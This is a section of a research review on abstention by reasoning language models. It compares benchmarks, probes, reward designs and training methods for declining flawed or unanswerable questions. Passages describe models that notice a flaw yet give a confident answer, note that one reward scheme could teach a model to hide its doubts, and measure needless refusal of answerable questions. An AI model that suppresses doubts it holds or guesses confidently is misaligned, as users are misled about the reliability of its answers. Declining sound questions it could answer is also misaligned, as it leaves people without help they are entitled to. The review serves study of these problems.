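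Having evidence to examine also seems to matter, though only for some models. Without documents or search, more thinking usually lowered abstention or changed little. With more thinking, the Qwen3 models lost 18 points without documents but gained 12 with them. Thinking also hurt GPT-5 mini without search but helped it with search. This makes sense because a model can check a page for a missing fact much more easily than its own memory. But the other seven models in DeclineCraft lost about 11 points with or without documents, so evidence isn't enough if the model responds to a missing fact by denying that the item exists.

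It is less clear whether the amount of thinking causes these effects. Developers can train a model's thinking and non-thinking modes on different examples, so switching modes can change more than response length. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent trend when they made Qwen3-8B think for longer about factual questions, but turning thinking on in Thakur and colleagues' version of the same model changed its abstention rate by 28 points when it was given documents. The tasks differ, but whether thinking is turned on may matter more than how long the model thinks.

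The other methods have similar problems. An effort setting may change things that outsiders can't see. Interrupting a model forces it to answer before it has finished reasoning. Adding "Wait" suggests that what the model has just written may be wrong, and that alone might explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined more questions.

The experiments also differ in both the kind of question and whether models were told they could abstain, so their effects are hard to separate. Kirichenko and colleagues used questions with missing information and didn't tell the models that they could decline, while Zhao and colleagues used answerable factual questions and usually did tell them. Longer thinking could well help a model notice that a maths problem lacks information and also make it more likely to guess at an obscure date, but none of these researchers varied the length of one model's thinking on both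 kinds of question under the same instructions.

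## Why models answer after noticing that a question is flawed

When a reasoning model answers a flawed question, its thinking sometimes shows that it had already found the flaw. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple problem where this could happen. Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats 2 slices. How many slices are left? The answer depends on how many slices the pizza had, which isn't given. It is 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24.

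A model can fail on this problem in three ways, shown here with invented responses:

- **It doesn't notice the flaw.** The thinking starts with "12 slices, so Bill gets 4 and Mark gets 3", and the final answer is 3.
- **It notices but answers.** The thinking includes "The total isn't given, but 12 works with both fractions, so it's probably 12." The final answer is still a bare 3.
- **It notices and keeps reasoning.** The thinking goes "The total isn't given. Maybe 12? It could be 24. Wait, let me reread the question", and continues like this until the model runs out of tokens.

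A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model missed the gap in the question or noticed it and answered anyway. Fixing the first problem requires models to get better at checking questions, and fixing the second requires them to get better at acting on what they find.

### Doubts that the final answer leaves out

The main AbstentionBench scores are based only on final answers, but Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge the thinking of R1 Distill and s1.1 along with their final answers. Recall rose because the thinking often expressed uncertainty about a flawed question even when the final answer was definite.

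However, precision fell, particularly for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. The size of both changes appears only in charts. The judge labelled more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, which suggests that the models also express doubt about sound questions. A model that always wrote "is that enough information?" would get perfect recall from this judge even if it couldn't tell flawed questions from sound ones. Some of the drop in precision could also come from errors by the judge, which nobody had checked on reasoning text.

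In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of HalluHard, removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems and discarded any that people could still solve. GPT-4o then read the tested models' thinking and marked each step that questioned whether the problem had a solution. The table shows results for three of the reasoning models.

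| Model | Thinking expresses doubt | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% |

The five chat models in the study abstained on 44% to 55% of the same problems.

The middle column counts every response with at least one step that GPT-4o marked as doubtful, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 54 steps per flawed problem. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 1% of steps, about 42% of responses that long would contain at least one wrongly marked step. Random errors can't be the whole explanation, since the first doubt came within about four steps on average. But the main results don't include the rate of doubt on the complete problems, which is needed for comparison to show that the doubts are about the missing number.

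Indirect evidence suggests that models notice the flaws. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per flawed problem and 4 times per complete one, and its responses to the flawed problems were more than twice as long. The flawed problems clearly affected its reasoning, though a very hard problem might have had the same effect.

### How many failures come from not noticing?

Gu and colleagues measured how often two reasoning models detected that a question lacked information and, separately, how often they abstained. The questions came from Fan and colleagues' collection and four AbstentionBench datasets. An LLM judge decided from each response whether the model had detected the missing information. Five people checked 200 abstentions by hand and found that the model had identified what was missing in every one, so the table counts all abstentions as detections. The two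 middle columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and method | Didn't notice | Noticed but didn't abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B, unchanged | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| With a prompt to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve training | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, unchanged | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
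| With a prompt to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve training | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Both unchanged models more often failed to notice the flaw than noticed it and answered anyway. The judge's prompt also states that the question lacks information, which probably biases the judge toward finding signs of detection, so the true share of unnoticed flaws could be even higher. Fan and colleagues' much higher rates of doubt come from a different mix of questions and a looser criterion, since a single doubtful step counts even if the model doesn't identify what is missing.

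Gu and colleagues propose Judge-Then-Solve, a method in which a model must first list what the question provides and what it needs, then write either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop thinking immediately and abstain. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward following the format, giving a final reply that matches the verdict, and answering or abstaining correctly.

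The method nearly eliminates the cases where a model notices a flaw without abstaining. That is partly by design, because a model that has written "UNANSWERABLE" and stopped thinking has little opportunity to work out an answer. Its effect on noticing was less consistent. R1 Distill detected far more flaws than before, but Qwen3-30B detected no more than it did with a simple prompt to check the question first. (For Qwen3-30B after ordinary reinforcement learning, the text of the paper gives a detection rate of 77.8% and its table 69.4%. The table above uses the lower figure.)

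Both models also started to decline some sound questions. R1 Distill went from answering all of them to answering 92.4%, and its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen3-30B answered 94.7%, and its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

### Models that never finish

Unlike Gu and colleagues, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report unfinished responses separately in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. They used altered competition problems from the collection Song, Shi and Zhao made for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They told models not to make extra assumptions and to write "I don't know" in a box, with a reason, if the problem was unsolvable.

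Responses fell into three categories: correct abstentions, "hallucinated answers" (which rest on invented details), and "cognitive fixation" (where the model reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens). These are the shares for 284 human-checked flawed problems.

| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
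| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Fixation was the more common failure for all five models. It was much rarer on 300 flawed school problems from UMWP, at 16% for the two smallest distilled models and below 2% for the other three. When the larger models failed on these problems, they nearly always gave a definite answer.

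The name "cognitive fixation" suggests that the model has detected the flaw but keeps working on the problem anyway. The definition, however, requires only an unfinished response. A model could also run out of tokens because it hasn't detected the flaw and is still trying to solve the problem as if it were merely hard. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the models failed to finish the intact versions, which would help distinguish these explanations. Their averages also don't quite fit the definition. If 55% of the first model's responses had used 10,000 tokens, its average would be above 5,500, but the published figure is 5,088.

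### Do the models know that the problem is unsolvable?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model recognised a flaw before failing by interrupting its reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. They interrupted unfinished responses wherever "wait" appeared, and responses that ended in a hallucinated answer at paragraph breaks. The model could abstain correctly when interrupted in more than half of the unfinished responses. The share was lower for responses that ended in a hallucinated answer, though it rose with model size.

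An "I don't know" could be a fluke, particularly when a long response can be interrupted at dozens of points, so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. They compared the explanations with reasons written by GPT-4o and found that the models often gave the correct reason. However, this prompt reveals that a flaw exists, and the researchers used it only on flawed questions. A correct explanation therefore shows only that the model can find the flaw once told there is one, and the model may not have noticed it before then.

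The researchers then looked for signs of recognition inside the models. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If *x* is the list for one token, the probe calculates

*p* = *σ*(*θ* · *x*)

where *θ* is a list of learned weights and *σ* turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Here *p* is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable.

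Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on the reasoning that models wrote for 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They kept the best layer for each model and averaged the probe's estimates over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.94 on the competition problems and 0.87 to 0.97 on the school problems, which they hadn't been trained on.

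A probe can usually detect that a problem is flawed, even though the model often fails to abstain. When interrupted, models said "I don't know" less often and less confidently in responses that ended in failure than in those that ended in abstention. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recognise the flaw but aren't confident enough to act on it.

### Interrupting the model at the right moment

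They used this result to build an intervention that requires no further training. While the model reasons, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. Once the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 for the competition problems, 0.5 for the school ones), the program adds an instruction to the reasoning saying that the question may lack information and that the model must stop and write "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing. The method can also end the reasoning early.

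The table shows results before and after the intervention. Accuracy is for the answerable problems.

| Model | Abstention, competition | Accuracy, competition | Abstention, school | Accuracy, school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 31% → 55% | 78% → 77% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 48% → 77% | 90% → 90% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% | 50% → 60% | 90% → 90% |
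| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 80% → 87% | 94% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 82% → 93% | 94% → 92% |

Abstention rose for every model, while accuracy on answerable problems never fell by more than about 2.5 points. But some of the new abstentions lacked a correct reason. On the competition problems, R1 Distill Qwen 7B abstained in 74% of its responses but correctly identified the flaw in only 62%.

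Most of the improvement depended on the added instruction. When Liu and colleagues ended the reasoning early without it, unfinished responses became less common, but hallucinated answers increased on the competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the share of unfinished responses fell by about 26 percentage points, while abstentions rose by 12 and hallucinated answers by 14. In the other four models, abstentions accounted for half to two thirds of the change. Many of the models going in circles were therefore not about to abstain, which is another reason to doubt that "fixation" always involves recognising the flaw.

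The probe was usually a better trigger for intervening than the model's own interim answers. On the competition problems, intervening whenever R1 Distill Qwen 7B gave an interim "I don't know" raised abstention to only 42%, compared with 74% when the probe was the trigger. For Qwen3-8B on the school problems, using the interim answers produced slightly more abstention than using the probe (91% against 87%) but lowered accuracy on the answerable problems by about four points.

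### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer one explanation for why a model would answer despite its doubts. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains some hallucination.

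They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and taking away *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *q* of being right is then worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points on average, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, while one with an 80% chance is worth +0.2.

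The Omniscience Index has the same penalty as *t* = 0.5, but its prompt doesn't explain the scoring. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it, answering more readily when the penalty for mistakes is small. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect if every other test still rewarded guessing.

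### Does the argument cover flawed questions?

The argument fits hard factual questions well. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions in SimpleQA and got three quarters of all the questions wrong. Answering nearly every question is a good strategy when wrong answers are not penalized.

The proof applies less directly to the pizza problem, because it assumes that some answer other than an abstention would score 1, and no number of slices deserves a point. A fair grader would give every answer 0, the same as an abstention, so guessing wouldn't raise the model's score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt.

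If a training set contains only answerable questions, training never rewards or penalizes abstention on unanswerable ones. The habit of answering those must then carry over from the answerable questions. This could plausibly happen through badly written problems. If a problem leaves out a detail but has a reference answer based on the usual assumption, a model that makes the assumption earns the reward, and a model that only points out the omission gets none. After enough problems like this, a model might well learn to fill in missing details, for example by assuming that a pizza has 12 slices.

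Gu and colleagues' results with ordinary reinforcement learning help show how much the choice of training questions matters. On answerable questions, a wrong answer earned 0 and an abstention earned −1, which encouraged guessing even more than usual. Abstention on flawed questions still rose from 19% to 53% in one model and from 21% to 64% in the other, because the training set included flawed questions on which abstaining earned 1. Song, Shi and Zhao's success with 10% altered problems fits this explanation.

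That reward also shows why noticing a possible flaw need not lead to abstaining. Suppose a model puts the probability that a question is flawed at *p*, and would solve it with probability *c* if it is sound. Ignoring a small adjustment for length, abstaining earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, while answering earns (1 − *p*)*c*. Abstaining is therefore better only when

*p* > (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c*)

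A model that solves 90% of sound questions would get more reward from abstaining only if it were more than about 66% sure that something was missing. At 50%, it would probably express doubt in its thinking, but answering would still bring a higher expected reward. The usual reward gives nothing for abstaining, so even strong suspicion would not make abstaining the better choice. Some of the gap between detection and abstention could therefore be a sensible response to the reward.

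*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes some confident fabrication to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers, and to reward models that learn this preference. This could explain why doubts that appear in a model's thinking are missing from its final answer. But preference training raised abstention recall by about ten points in Tülu 3, where researchers can isolate its effect.

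Fan and colleagues suggest that endless reasoning comes from reinforcement learning that doesn't limit length enough, and that distillation then passes it on to other models. When asked "What is the value of a?" without context, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and eventually answered 2. To test whether this behavior spreads, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote longer responses to school maths problems and abstained less on the flawed ones. But DeepSeek-R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so the examples taught the chat model to answer unanswerable questions as well as to reason at length, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

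### What would separate the explanations?

The most useful missing experiment would train a model only on answerable questions, penalising wrong answers, and then test it on both hard questions and flawed ones. The model should abstain more on both if the incentive to guess is the main problem, but only on the hard questions if it needs practice with flawed ones.

Adding flawed questions without rewarding abstention wouldn't be a useful comparison, because under Group Relative Policy Optimization every attempt at such a question would get a reward of 0. Every advantage would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

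Another experiment could test whether models answer because they only weakly suspect a flaw. Researchers could ask a model for the probability that a question is flawed, then vary the stated penalty for a wrong answer. A model that uses this estimate to decide whether to answer should abstain more often as the penalty rises. If a model reports a 95% chance of a flaw but still answers at any penalty, weak suspicion can't explain why.

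All of these tests need a reliable way to tell whether a model has noticed the flaw. A phrase such as "wait, is this enough information?" is poor evidence, since models may also write it about sound questions. The evidence is much stronger if the model writes, without a hint, that the number of slices is missing, and doesn't write this when the question includes the number. Even then, the written reasoning may not determine the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite research suggesting that the logic in reasoning text can be misleading.

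A probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, but it shows only that the activations contain information about whether a question is flawed, not that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies flawed questions, such as long, hesitant reasoning, rather than the flaw itself. Its success on school problems makes it unlikely that it learned only the wording of the competition set, but hesitant reasoning would appear in both sets.

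Researchers could check for this by training a classifier on the reasoning text alone and seeing whether the probe does better. They could also shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with unanswerable questions. If this made the model abstain more on sound questions, and the opposite shift made it abstain less on flawed ones, that would be good evidence that the model uses this information to decide whether to answer. Liu and colleagues used the probe only to choose when to add an instruction, so their results show that an outside program can use the signal, but not that the model itself does.

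## What changes when models are prompted or trained to abstain

A model that declines every question has perfect abstention recall, so higher recall alone is weak evidence that a remedy works. The model may have become better at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or it may just decline more of both.

### Along the curve or beyond it

Suppose a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If it declines whenever some internal signal of doubt passes a threshold, lowering the threshold will raise both rates. The pairs of rates it can reach this way form a trade-off curve. A remedy that only changes the threshold moves the model along this curve. Improving the signal moves it beyond the curve, so it can decline more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones.

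Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, offers a simple measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of question:

*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*O*)

Here *R* is abstention recall and *O* is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If the model's doubt follows a bell curve for each kind of question, and the two curves are equally wide, *d′* is the distance between their centres, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

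The model above has a *d′* of 1.9. If a new prompt made it decline 90% of unanswerable questions and 27% of answerable ones, *d′* would still be 1.9, so the prompt would only have made the model more cautious. With rates of 90% and 10%, *d′* would be 2.6, and the model would be better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The bell curves are a simplification, and the *d′* values below are calculated from published rates, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

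### Prompting

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question) can raise abstention on AbstentionBench. They don't think it fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. A model that became more willing to abstain on every question would also decline more of the questions it should decline, so judging a prompt also requires measuring how often the model abstains needlessly.

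In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report both rates for three chat models. They tested each model on about 2,900 questions, with and without five worked examples, one of which was unanswerable.

| Model | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% → 59.2% | 18.8% → 23.2% | −0.4 → 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% → 45.9% | 12.7% → 12.5% | 1.1 → 1.0 |
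| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% → 66.2% | 11.5% → 15.0% | 1.4 → 1.5 |

The examples made the 32B model somewhat more cautious and left the 7B model's rates almost unchanged. Only the smallest model, the 3B, became much better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Without the examples, it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. The scoring counts a boxed "I don't know" as declining, so the examples may have helped the 3B model partly by showing it the format.

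The examples improved the 7B model's explanations but barely changed how often it declined to answer. It correctly named what was missing on 2.3% of the unanswerable questions without the examples and on 36.7% with them.

Stricter instructions can make models decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues saw this on DeclineCraft when they tried a prompt from another benchmark that tells models to answer only from the supplied text.

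### Rewarding a correct diagnosis

Liang and colleagues also trained the 3B model to abstain, and called the result Abstain-R1. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from AbstentionBench questions, then used reinforcement learning on altered and unaltered maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

One unanswerable problem defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The table shows the points a response earns in addition to one point for correct formatting.

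| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second language model compares the explanation with a reference, so naming *y* earns the full point, while objecting to *x* earns 0.3. On an answerable question, admitting ignorance scores worse than guessing. The training therefore teaches the model to find flaws in questions but discourages it from admitting that a sound problem is too hard.

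Liang and colleagues report several variants, which help to show what each part of the training did.

| Version of the 3B model | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | Correct on answerable | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 1.5 |
| Both, with no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.3 |
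| Both, with the penalty (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.3 |

Abstain-R1 separates answerable from unanswerable questions far better than the untrained model and somewhat better than the same model given five examples. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, so the training did more than make the model more cautious. The penalty for needless abstention changed only how readily the model abstains, since *d′* is the same with and without it.

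A model trained with reinforcement learning alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions at least as well as the full Abstain-R1 method. But it correctly explained the flaw in only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for Abstain-R1, so the supervised stage seems to have mainly improved the explanations.

Abstain-R1 abstained more readily than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and declined more of the unanswerable questions, but it was no better at distinguishing them from answerable ones. DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% of the unanswerable questions and only 8.5% of the answerable ones, for a *d′* of 1.4.

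Training on unanswerable problems made Abstain-R1 less accurate on answerable ones. A version trained without them declined almost nothing, but answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, ten points more than Abstain-R1. Song, Shi and Zhao saw a similar drop when they mixed unanswerable problems into maths training.

### Stopping once the gap is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for abstaining and for doing so promptly. Before designing this reward, called SURE, they looked for the first sentence in each model's reasoning that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, that sentence appeared within about the first 25% of the reasoning, but the models kept reasoning after it.

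The finding depends on a judge that labels each sentence separately. On about 700 test sentences, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't) was 87%. If it wrongly flagged one sentence in ten as mentioning missing information, it would average one false detection in the first ten sentences, even if the model hadn't found the gap. The prompt's warning that information might be missing also encourages early mentions. Some early detections could therefore be false alarms or repetitions of the warning.

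For a response whose reasoning has *n* sentences, with the first mention of missing information at sentence *k*, the reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *acc* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

where *acc* is 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no mention of missing information in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero. These invented responses to an unanswerable question show how the parts combine.

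| Reasoning | Final reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the gap at sentence 10, stops at 12 | Abstains | 0.92 |
| Names the gap at sentence 10, stops at 40 | Abstains | 0.63 |
| Never names the gap | Guesses | 0.50 |
| Names the gap at sentence 10, stops at 40 | Guesses | 0.13 |

The last two rows show a possible weakness. A guess gets more reward if the model never mentions the gap, so a model that hasn't yet learned to abstain could learn to leave out its doubts. A model could also get more reward by delaying the first mention. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention came about as early as before, or earlier, and that the reasoning after it got shorter.

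They trained four small reasoning models this way and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. The figures are averages.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 | 689 |
| Correct outcome only | −2 points | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correct outcome, minus a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 | 275 |

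SURE shortened reasoning by 44% overall. It also increased abstention by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, or 17.5 points according to its results section. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

All three rewards raised abstention, and rewarding the outcome alone lowered accuracy no more on average than SURE did. SURE's clearest advantage is therefore in length. On the AbstentionBench questions, it may also have improved the trade-off between recall and accuracy. For most categories, SURE raised the recall of the three 4-billion-parameter models from 69% to 77% and left accuracy at 72%. Rewarding only the outcome raised recall to 85%, but accuracy fell to 69%.

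Accuracy can hold steady even if needless abstention rises, because the same training could have made the models better at solving problems. Tsvilodub and colleagues report needless abstention for one model, Qwen3-4B, which declined 18.4% of answerable questions after SURE training and 33.3% under the probe-based interruptions that Liu and colleagues proposed in their AAAI paper. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't give the original model's rate, which is needed to tell whether SURE moved the model beyond its curve.

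A table in their appendix also gives some reason to doubt that the loss of accuracy was small. On school maths problems, a half-trained version of Phi-4-mini answered 92% correctly and the finished version 73%. Two of the other models dropped by about 20 points. If the researchers tested both versions in the same way, the second half of the training reduced accuracy much more than an average loss of three points suggests.

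### Rewarding "I don't know" on hard problems

A model can also learn to abstain from well-posed problems that it would probably get wrong. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for abstaining in a maze, Minesweeper and maths. In maths, they trained language models on problems with known answers. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned *c*, and a wrong answer earned 0. A model with probability *q* of solving a problem earns more on average by abstaining when *q* is below *c*, so a larger *c* encourages more caution.

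Training with this reward and a standard algorithm often fails. With *c* at 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on every training problem. Once a model abstains on nearly every attempt, it produces too few correct answers to reverse the shift, and the updates shrink toward zero.

The method that Arora and colleagues propose, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log *p<sub>S</sub>* + *c* log(1 − *p<sub>E</sub>*)

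where *p<sub>S</sub>* is the probability of a correct answer and *p<sub>E</sub>* the probability of a wrong one. Raising *p<sub>S</sub>* from 1% to 2% adds only 0.01 to an ordinary average reward, but it adds about 0.69 to log *p<sub>S</sub>*. Rare successes therefore keep a strong influence on the training. With the same *c*, the 1.7B model ended up solving 21% of the training problems and abstaining on 58%.

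Each maths model was trained at five values of *c* at once, with each value paired with a sentence in the prompt. The most cautious sentence is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A user can then choose how cautious the model should be by changing the sentence, without retraining the model.

On AIME, a hard school maths competition, switching Qwen3-4B-Base from the boldest sentence to the most cautious one cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 points, from roughly 21% to 18%. Declining at random until wrong answers fell that far would also have removed almost nine tenths of the correct answers.

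Changing the sentence shifts the model's balance between solving more problems and making fewer errors. At any given error rate, GracefulRL also solved more problems than a model trained to state its confidence and then held to a confidence cut-off.

The model sometimes gives a sensible reason to abstain. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, it found that two whole numbers would have to multiply to 5/3, which is impossible. It wrote that it might have made a mistake or need a different method, and abstained. A model trained in the ordinary way tended to end such passages with "I'll guess".

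### Does it carry over to other subjects?

Arora and colleagues then ran the maths-trained 4B model on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, which cover subjects such as history, medicine and moral dilemmas. About 45% of the prompts were unanswerable. The average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. The chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.590.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. A model that declined all 8,220 prompts would score about 0.62, ahead of the chat model and not far behind GracefulRL's best result. Arora and colleagues don't report recall and precision, and very different models could get the same pooled score of 0.677. One might be a useful assistant that declines 60% of the unanswerable questions and 14% of the answerable ones. Another might decline 90% of the unanswerable questions but also 61% of the answerable ones, which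 is too many for it to be useful.

The two models were also tested differently. GracefulRL's prompt included instructions for saying "I don't know", and only that exact phrase counted as abstaining. The chat model was tested with AbstentionBench's own procedure, in which an LLM judge accepts many kinds of hedging.

AbstentionBench puts GracefulRL at a disadvantage because it counts every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even if the model would have answered wrongly. The maths training rewarded abstaining when the model would have been wrong. The rising score shows that the cautionary sentences still affect the model outside maths, but it is unclear whether its judgement about when to abstain carries over too.

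Training Abstain-R1 raised its refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 59 points when the questions came from the same datasets as its supervised training. On Abstain-QA, which it had never seen, the rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%, so *d′* rose from 0.5 to 0.7. On SelfAware, also unseen, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but Liang and colleagues don't report how the model treated the answerable ones. Some of the skill seems to carry over to new datasets, though much less than the 59-point rise would suggest.

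### Abstaining without training for it

A separate program can make the decision to abstain, so the model doesn't have to learn it. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method called TAPS, which trains a model only to answer correctly. The separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate falls below a threshold.

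They compare methods at the same coverage (their term for the attempt rate), so that a model can't look better merely by declining more. At coverage *c*, the share of the given answers that are wrong is

risk = *r*<sub>0</sub> / *c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − *G*<sub>dis</sub> × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the share of wrong answers before training or abstention. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of unanswered questions that the original model got wrong.

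Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects a net 5 of them, and the trained model then declines to answer 30 questions, 24 of which the original model had got wrong. That leaves 11 wrong answers out of 70, a risk of 16%. The formula divides the improvement between better answering (the net 5 corrections) and better abstaining (the 24 withheld questions that the original model had got wrong).

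Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% when they instead chose which questions the original model should decline using semantic entropy, which asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's advantage over this method came entirely from giving more correct answers.

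When TAPS estimated confidence with a probe on the model's activations, its risk was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons and 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points; TAPS was slightly worse on the other two. The result is closer to a tie with TruthRL, the strongest competitor, which is still notable for a method with no training in abstention. TAPS beat two other training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

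TAPS also lets a developer change the threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. They didn't test GracefulRL, whose adjustable prompts might overcome the objection that abstention training gives developers little control over coverage.

All the questions in this comparison have answers. Some of the confidence estimates could fail on flawed questions. For example, a model that always assumes a pizza has 12 slices will give the same answer every time, so its semantic entropy will be low, which is taken as a sign of confidence. A probe trained on flawed questions might do better, but the study doesn't include that test.

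### Why DeclineCraft gave a worse result

Thakur and colleagues used their Minecraft questions to test three models trained to abstain, and concluded that the training moved the models along the trade-off curve. One was Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to answer from supplied documents and to refuse when they don't contain the answer. The training raised its correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions.

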